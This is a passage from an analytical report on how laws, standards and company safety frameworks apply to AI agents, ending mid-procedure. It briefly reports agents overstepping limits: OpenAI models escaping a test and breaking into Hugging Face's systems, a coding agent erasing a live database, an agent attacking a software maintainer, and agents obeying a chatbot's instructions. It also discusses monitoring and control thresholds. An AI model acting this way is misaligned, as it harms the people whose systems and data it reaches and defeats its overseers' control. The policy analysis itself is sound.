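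The second edition describes agents as they were on December 31, 2025, and some entries are now out of date. It lists Claude Code as asking permission to run commands and edit files, but Anthropic's automatic check now replaces most of those prompts for many users. The method for signing web requests, which only ChatGPT Agent used at the time, has become a working-group draft. OpenClaw, the software behind both the deleted emails and the attack on the maintainer, wasn't among the 95 products that Staufer and colleagues considered.

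## What binding law requires of agents and where it stops

Companies disclose little about their agents voluntarily, so outsiders often depend on what the law requires. The table lists the main laws that can apply to agents, none of which applies to a system just because it is an agent.

| Law | What triggers its main duties | What doesn't trigger them | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Use in a listed field, such as recruitment | Autonomy, or access to money and live data | Coverage; for the agents it covers, means and evidence |
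| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A model's general capabilities, presumed from the computing power used to train it | What a customer connects the model to | Coverage of the finished agent; means of enforcement |
| UK data protection law | Use of personal data, with extra duties for important automated decisions | Harm that involves no personal data | Coverage and assignment |
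| California's SB 53 | Training compute and the developer's revenue | How a deployer uses the model | Coverage |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering generated content to the public | Actions and internal use | Coverage |

### Not named but covered

The EU AI Act doesn't mention AI agents, but it applies to AI systems in general. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, includes systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent that books a flight fits this description.

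A more careful version of the claim is that the definition concerns outputs, while agents take actions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied to a lawmaker in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* objects that her reply left open whether an action counts as an output. How agents work largely answers that question, because a model acts by producing a tool call, which is text, and the scaffold carries it out. It is hard to see why that text would stop being an output because a computer reads it instead of a person.

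The European Commission has since addressed agents on its help desk for the Act, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The law firm ECIJA, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), reads the answer as express confirmation that the Act covers agents, even though it doesn't define them. The Commission's answer doesn't bind the courts, but a company that relied on the opposite reading would be taking a considerable risk.

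Being covered may not amount to much, however, because the Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses.

### One agent that screens applicants and one that books travel

Suppose a company in the EU buys two agents. One reads job applications, ranks the applicants, rejects the weakest and arranges interviews. The other books employees' flights and hotels with a company card.

| Rule in the Act | Applicant-screening agent | Travel-booking agent |
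|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation | Apply | Apply |
| Making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies if it converses with applicants | Applies if it converses with travellers or phones a hotel |
| Risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight | Apply from December 2, 2027 | Don't apply |
| Telling people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | Applies from December 2, 2027 | Doesn't apply |
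| Duties concerning the underlying model | Fall on the model's developer | Fall on the model's developer |

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use in Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, so a tool that put every CV into the same format might be exempt. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, as an agent does when it ranks applicants by their likely performance.

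The Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system stays high-risk under the draft even when a person is involved in its decisions. The employer therefore can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve every rejection. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the draft also treats components that jointly influence a listed decision as one system, so splitting the work between several agents wouldn't help either.

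The travel agent isn't high-risk, even if it works alone all day, holds employees' passport details and can spend thousands of euros. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might grade it higher than the screening agent for autonomy and efficacy, but neither affects the Act's classification. The high-risk duties also wouldn't apply to a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, even if it could erase a car rental company's database, because managing that database isn't a listed use.

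There is a reasonable case for classifying by use. A rejected applicant may lose a livelihood without knowing why, whereas a traveller with a wrong ticket can see the mistake and complain to the seller. Lawmakers would also struggle to write an autonomy threshold that stayed accurate. But the list leaves a gap for agents that can do serious and irreversible damage in ordinary business, and that gap is wider for agents than for the advisory systems most of the list describes.

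A general-purpose agent can also become high-risk without any change to its software. If an employer asks the AI agent it uses to book travel to shortlist job applicants, the employer has changed the system's purpose and can become its provider. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, notes that builders of agents need enough information from model and tool suppliers to test the whole system. The employer may not get that information, because Article 25 doesn't require the original provider to hand over documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

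### The postponed duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed both. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that law, the delay is 16 months for Annex III uses, to December 2, 2027, and 12 months for regulated products, to August 2, 2028. A system already on the market when the duties start generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly.

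One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. For now, an employer can use a screening agent without following any of the Act's rules on logging or human oversight, although data protection and discrimination law already apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that agent providers are subject to such laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, all at the same time.

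### What the high-risk rules ask for

From December 2027, the screening agent's provider will have to manage the agent's risks throughout its life, document how it works, test its accuracy and security, and give the employer instructions. Providers of recruitment systems check their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the agent before it goes on sale. The employer will have to follow the instructions, monitor the agent and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk.

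Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs, but the Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. It doesn't require a screening agent's log to record who approved a rejection, which version of the model was used or which documents the agent read. Nian and colleagues proved that a log without a field for approvals cannot show whether someone approved an action.

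The provider and the employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. An applicant who suspects discrimination after a year of rejections might find that the earliest records no longer exist. The Act could leave this gap in evidence even when a company fully complies. A detailed standard could close the part of the gap caused by fields missing from the logs.

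Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can effectively oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which makes this one of the few places in the Act where an agent's autonomy matters. Autonomy doesn't make a system high-risk, but a high-risk system with more autonomy needs more oversight under Article 14.

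Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm each match made by a remote biometric identification system. It doesn't require anyone to approve each of the screening agent's decisions, which is probably sensible given how bad people are at reviewing decisions one by one. Suppose the agent rejects 500 applicants overnight. A recruiter could check the borderline cases in the morning and invite some of them back if the vacancy was still open. But if the agent had deleted all the applications and there was no backup, the recruiter couldn't use the power to reverse its decisions.

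The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. But the Act sets no maximum workload and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. A company could train one recruiter, provide a stop button and have that person watch ten agents at once. A regulator or court would decide whether this was "effective" oversight, probably after something had gone wrong. Until then, the company could believe it was complying while its overseer lacked the time to do the job, which is a gap in means.

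### Who has to be told about the agent

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*, reports that the Commission issued guidelines on them in July. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious.

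Article 50 requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. If the travel agent phones a hotel, the receptionist should be told that the caller is a machine. If it fills in the hotel's online booking form, no person is interacting with it, so the duty doesn't seem to apply. The Act therefore wouldn't settle a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity over whether a shopping assistant must identify itself to a shop. It also doesn't require the agent to carry an identifier that links it to a user or deployer.

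People who run agents privately may have no duties under the Act. It exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. It also exempts free and open-source systems, except when they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules. The unidentified person behind the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer may well have been outside the Act. If so, that person would have had no duties under it even if identified.

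### Models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply to many other companies. Every provider must give certain information about its model to companies that build on it, though open-source models have some exemptions. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

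The Commission can also put a model in this group after considering other criteria, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Agent properties can therefore help trigger duties under this part of the Act. But the criteria describe the model, and its developer usually doesn't know which bank accounts or databases each customer has connected to it.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. This could make every agent built on a model safer, for example if the provider discovers in testing that the model often looks for stray passwords when a task goes wrong. However, the provider isn't responsible for the risk that a single customer loses a database. These duties also don't cover the company that builds the scaffold, unless it also counts as a provider of the model.

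Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The requests cover, among other things, how providers secure their models and allow independent testing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

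That is a small team for a job that can require weeks of testing per model. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or expertise. The Office also depends on providers to report problems. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models left a test environment.

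Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes a safety problem. For agents, cutting off access may be more useful than a recall because it removes a capability but leaves the model available for safer work.

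Most large providers try to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. One of its commitments is to allocate four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains how to interpret this commitment. A clear allocation can close gaps in who is responsible within the model's provider, but it doesn't determine who is responsible at the companies that build and use the agent.

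### Research, testing and internal use

Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions that matter for agents still in development. The research exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. According to Recital 25 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), other AI systems remain subject to the Act when used for research, so a commercial coding agent doesn't become exempt because a laboratory buys it.

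The testing exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and developers must still obey other EU law.

The testing exclusion wouldn't cover a trial of the screening agent on real applicants before launch. If the developer runs one outside an officially supervised test programme, Article 60 generally requires an approved plan and the applicants' informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. A trial of the travel agent in real hotels would also fall outside the exclusion, but Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems, so its conditions wouldn't protect the hotels.

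The Act is less clear about tests that reach the real world by accident. It defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. If a developer runs a cybersecurity test in what it believes is a sealed environment and the agent gets into another company's computers, the developer could argue that this was still laboratory testing. The other company could reply that its computers were real, whatever the developer had intended. The developer's argument is closer to the wording of the definition, but the other company's fits the purpose of the limit better.

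The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This duty is hard to reconcile with an exclusion for testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release, because the Act is product legislation based on placing things on the market.

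One way to reconcile the two is to say that a provider that releases a model must also have managed its risks during development. This would give developers a reason to be careful, but the regulator might have to wait for the release before acting. If the developer abandoned the model after an accident, there might never be a release. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, there may be a gap in coverage at the stage when developers know least about what a new agent will do.

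Companies also use models internally for months before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act can cover this internal use, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". On Pistillo's reading, an agent that a company used in its EU offices would be covered once testing ended, unless the agent's sole purpose was scientific research.

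This reading is plausible for systems but weaker for models. The scope provision refers to placing general-purpose models on the market and doesn't mention putting them into service. Recital 97 also suggests that the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer in California whose agents work only on its own research might fall outside the Act altogether. Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

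### UK data protection law

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data protection law applies whenever an organisation uses an agent to process personal data. The law doesn't depend on a list of uses, so it covers the travel agent's handling of passport details as well as the screening agent's handling of CVs. If an agent accidentally deletes customers' bookings, that can be a personal data breach, which the organisation must report to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The law may not apply if an agent sends a company's money to the wrong supplier, because that mistake may not involve personal data.

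Autonomy matters more directly here than in the AI Act's classification. Extra safeguards apply when an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. If the screening agent rejected applicants by itself, the employer would have to tell them about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Having a recruiter approve every rejection without looking at the applications would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

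The regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), announced on October 8, 2026 that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the ICO hadn't found anyone in breach. The ICO has also acknowledged that current model training is technically difficult to reconcile with data protection law, a problem it is raising with the government.

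Nevinson's statement rules out one defence but leaves open which company is responsible. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When an agent chooses its own sources and sends data to tools run by other companies, it can be hard to tell which company made that decision. The ICO opened a call for evidence in October covering this question, security and logging (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

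The UK ICO's 30 questions to AI agent builders covered tamper-evident logs, agent identifiers and keeping sessions separate (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). These address practical weaknesses in current agents. For example, keeping sessions separate could stop an agent from carrying confidential material from one employee's task into another's.

The ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that will affect agents. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on how existing law applies to AI in advertising, still lists the code as forthcoming. The code could close much of the gap in assigning responsibility by explaining who the controller is in common arrangements, but it can't extend data protection law to harms that involve no personal data.

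### US state and federal law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Pistillo contrasts SB 53 with the EU AI Act because SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess risks from the internal use of their models.

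The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. These behaviours count only if they risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must therefore consider some dangers that arise from a model's autonomy, but that autonomy doesn't bring a smaller developer or a deployer within the law.

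Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped a test and copied another company's files but hurt nobody, the incident might not count, though it could if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition can therefore miss incidents that cause limited damage but are serious warnings, the kind regulators would most want to learn from. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is small for a company of this size.

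New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law requires the buyer of an agent to check the agent's credentials, keep its logs or supervise its work.

Raji and Bashir found no federal governance framework specific to agents. Older federal laws on discrimination, computer access and unfair business practices still apply, and some cover agents without mentioning them, as the cases against Workday and Perplexity show. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but possible lawsuits make it harder for companies to know which duties will last.

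### Chinese rules

China's main binding rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

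An AI travel agent offered to the public would come under the 2023 measures because it generates text for its users, whether or not it could also pay for a hotel. An invoice agent that a company used only internally would normally fall outside them. The measures leave a gap in how they cover actions, because a payment order with harmless text can still empty an account.

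## What voluntary frameworks and standards ask for

Most laws that apply to agents leave companies to decide what an agent can access and when a person must approve its actions. Governments and standards bodies have published voluntary advice on both, and the largest AI developers have written rules for their most dangerous models.

### Singapore's advice to companies that use agents

In January 2026 Singapore released a governance framework for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the digital ministry, presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator that wrote the framework, revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model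 AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront:** choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools, data and freedom before anyone uses it.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable:** divide responsibilities within the company and with suppliers, and decide which actions need approval.
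- **Implement technical controls and processes:** restrict tools, test the whole workflow, launch gradually and keep monitoring.
- **Enable end-user responsibility:** tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact if it fails, and train staff so that they can still do the work without it.

To assess the risks, a company considers how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Mistakes are more likely if the agent has more autonomy, a more complex task or more contact with untrusted websites. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow. Like GovTech's list of capabilities, action-space includes access.

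IMDA then recommends giving the agent only the tools and data its task needs, making it follow a set procedure where possible, and running risky work in an isolated environment. It prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt. For an invoice agent, this could mean a payment tool that rejects any order above $5,000, whatever the agent decides.

Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and listed in a central register. Its permissions should normally expire, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA accepts that current identity systems struggle when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents.

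A token limited to the test environment would have kept the PocketOS agent out of the live database. However, a forgotten token can be missing from a central register, just as it can be missing from a developer's declaration form.

### Where a person has to approve

IMDA recommends human approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above a threshold the user has set. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. A company that applied this literally to an agent answering customers' emails would need someone to approve every reply, and that person would probably soon stop reading them. IMDA lets companies choose their own checkpoints, so a company can avoid this problem but may also omit a checkpoint it needs.

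IMDA suggests keeping reviewers attentive with short requests that make the risk clear, and requiring written reasons for high-risk decisions. If no approver is available, the software should refuse the action. Companies should also track how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, as it was for the hospital's diagnostic system, because it doesn't show whether reviewers are still reading. IMDA's suggested measures don't include planting errors to check this.

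### What the case studies show

The revised framework includes 14 case studies from companies and public bodies. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent for internal IT requests and sorted the requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of them, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems, security settings and permissions.

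The sorting is sensible in principle, but Dayos describes the requests in the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful. Withdrawing access from the wrong person doesn't undo what that person has already read or copied. The user confirms the agent's proposed action, but that doesn't protect against an impostor. A reviewer checks a sample of these decisions only every two weeks. A request for access also looks a lot like a change to permissions, which the agent isn't supposed to handle at all.

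Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has stricter controls on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which records the agent can use and how much it can transfer in total. A protected hardware environment checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay in that environment, so the agent can't leak them. A hidden instruction in an expense claim couldn't raise the transfer limit, though the director could still set it too high.

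The case studies don't all follow the framework's advice. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives the system access to as much company information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. This is hard to reconcile with giving each agent the minimum access it needs. The company is more careful with an agent that talks to outsiders: it gets selected information, and employees vet each question before the agent receives it.

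Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their test is more informative because it reports failures. The agents sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses after a chatbot told them to. When they filled in applications for social assistance, they often included personal details that the form didn't need.

None of the 14 studies reports an error rate for an agent in regular use, though Dayos reports that its agent saves $121,000 a year in software licences. The studies are good evidence that some companies can put these controls in place, but not that the controls work or that most companies have them.

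### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Two older, more general standards cover agents in much less detail. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, organises a company's work on AI under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it can apply to agents. It recommends an inventory of AI systems, clear roles, defined processes for human oversight and a way to switch a system off. It doesn't specify which tools an agent may have, how one agent may delegate to another or which actions need approval. A company could nominally comply with an oversight process that requires one officer to check 4,000 of its invoice agent's payments a day.

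ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it, which NIST's framework doesn't provide for. But the certificate covers the management system, within a scope the organisation has defined, and doesn't show that a particular agent is safe. For example, the standard includes a control on event logs but doesn't list the fields an investigator would need to reconstruct a disputed payment.

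This generality has some advantages. A standard that named particular tools in 2023 would already be out of date, and a company needs someone in charge of AI risk before it can decide anything about agents. But that person won't find a description of a safe agent in either document.

In early 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, started the AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks companies how to identify an agent, what information its identity needs to include and how existing standards might have to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*,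 the aim is to trace each action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority. The project would adapt widely used login and permission standards such as OAuth rather than develop entirely new ones.

The work on identity is still at an early stage. The NCCoE's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as "potential". The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and is still collecting comments. It has not yet drafted a project description or a guide that companies could follow.

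### Capability thresholds at the AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use a kind of capability classification in their safety frameworks. Each company defines dangerous abilities, tests models for them, and adds safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

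The Critical threshold first had practical consequences in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. After tests and expert assessments of its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

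In this case the threshold led to real safeguards, but OpenAI had to work out many of them as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had noted that the framework didn't yet specify what would happen at the Critical level. An outsider could therefore check whether OpenAI had responded, but couldn't compare its response with an earlier promise.

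The threshold was also open to dispute. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI was then rating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High, and says Astra wasn't involved in the break-in.

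OpenAI wrote the definition and also decides how to apply it. Its position is defensible under the part that refers to "many" systems, since one break-in doesn't show that a model can break into systems widely. The position is harder to defend under the part about new attacks, which doesn't require more than one target. Whether that part applies depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and how general the models' goal was.

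### How the three companies compare

The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in force since July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Studies long-range autonomy but sets no threshold for it | Threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, with sensitive access and some capacity for autonomy and deception | Thresholds for reasoning that could let a model undermine human control |
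| AI research | Critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or AI progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Threshold if models can replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation | Thresholds for substantially faster AI progress, and for automating any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |
| Internal use | Safeguards during development at Critical | Public risk reports cover the most capable internal models | Safety reviews of large-scale internal use beyond the AI research thresholds |
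| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes closest of these to classifying agents, because it depends on what people have connected the model to and how much they rely on it. The same model could meet the threshold when it runs much of a company's research but not when it serves as a chatbot. But "highly relied on" and "extensive access" are difficult to measure, and Anthropic can't observe every customer's setup. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies for now.

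Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research look similar but could give different results. If automation tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but could still fall short of the speed OpenAI sets for its Critical level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist. It also notes that in the GPT-5.5 safety report, outside evaluators tested for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. This omission is important because a company has a strong commercial reason to keep automating its own research.

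Anthropic has also had trouble measuring this. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's AI research threshold at the time, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its current policy emphasizes publishing arguments about risk more than passing fixed tests.

Internal use matters because a company's own agents may have access to its code, its computers and the training of the next model. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas than the models it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Under these rules, a new model could work inside the company for several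 weeks before outsiders learned of the risk.

Tests before use can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and then restored limited use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges that the company hadn't been monitoring all the training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.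 A capable agent can do a lot in that hour, so its environment has to stay isolated until the work is paused.

### Who checks the companies

The companies mostly check themselves. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. A report could pass that review because it was on time and had all the required sections and signatures, even if its conclusion about the risk was wrong.

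Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review the substance of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. This is a useful check, particularly because reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and are allowed to publish their criticisms. But the trust is part of the company's governance, and a reviewer can't stop a release.

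Investors can look up who signed a company's audited accounts, but it isn't clear from outside who does the preparedness work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

### Do soft rules work?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can be updated quickly. Singapore revised its framework within four months, and Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. OpenAI changed its security and monitoring requirements within weeks of a serious incident. Over the same period, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

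Lawmakers can also build on voluntary frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that company frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A legislature would have found it much harder to invent capability thresholds without those frameworks.

A company can weaken a voluntary rule as quickly as it can strengthen one. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it means the commitment is weakest under intense competition, when outsiders most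 need it.

Anthropic made a smaller change in the same way in 2024. It disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poor-quality tests. That reason is sensible, but the company didn't need outside approval for the change.

OpenAI's response to Astra is the strongest evidence that voluntary rules can constrain a company. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These decisions were expensive, but OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face break-in as well as the threshold, so it is impossible to say how much it would have done without the public embarrassment.

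There is little evidence of wider uptake. Half of the 30 products in the latest AI Agent Index refer to a safety framework, but only three have documented third-party testing. IMDA doesn't report how many companies follow its framework. Writing a document takes much less effort than limiting an agent's access, so the number of published frameworks is weak evidence of how many agents have effective limits.

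SB 53 combines the two approaches by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they write. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both address their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach. A company that broke a promise in its main safety policy might therefore not have broken the law.

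None of these company frameworks would have applied to the deletion at PocketOS, which was far less severe than the catastrophic harms they address. Singapore's advice covers that kind of failure, and a customer can make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract. IMDA suggests asking suppliers for separate agent identities, access keys with narrow permissions, and logs of tool calls. A bank can probably insist on these, but a startup that rents storage on a cloud provider's standard terms usually has to accept what the provider offers or go elsewhere.

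## Locating a gap: the procedure worked through

Laws, standards and company frameworks each deal with some of what agents do. Whoever is responsible for a particular agent has to work out what they leave uncovered, and can do so one action at a time:

1. List everything the agent can do with its present tools and access, and mark what it has permission to do.
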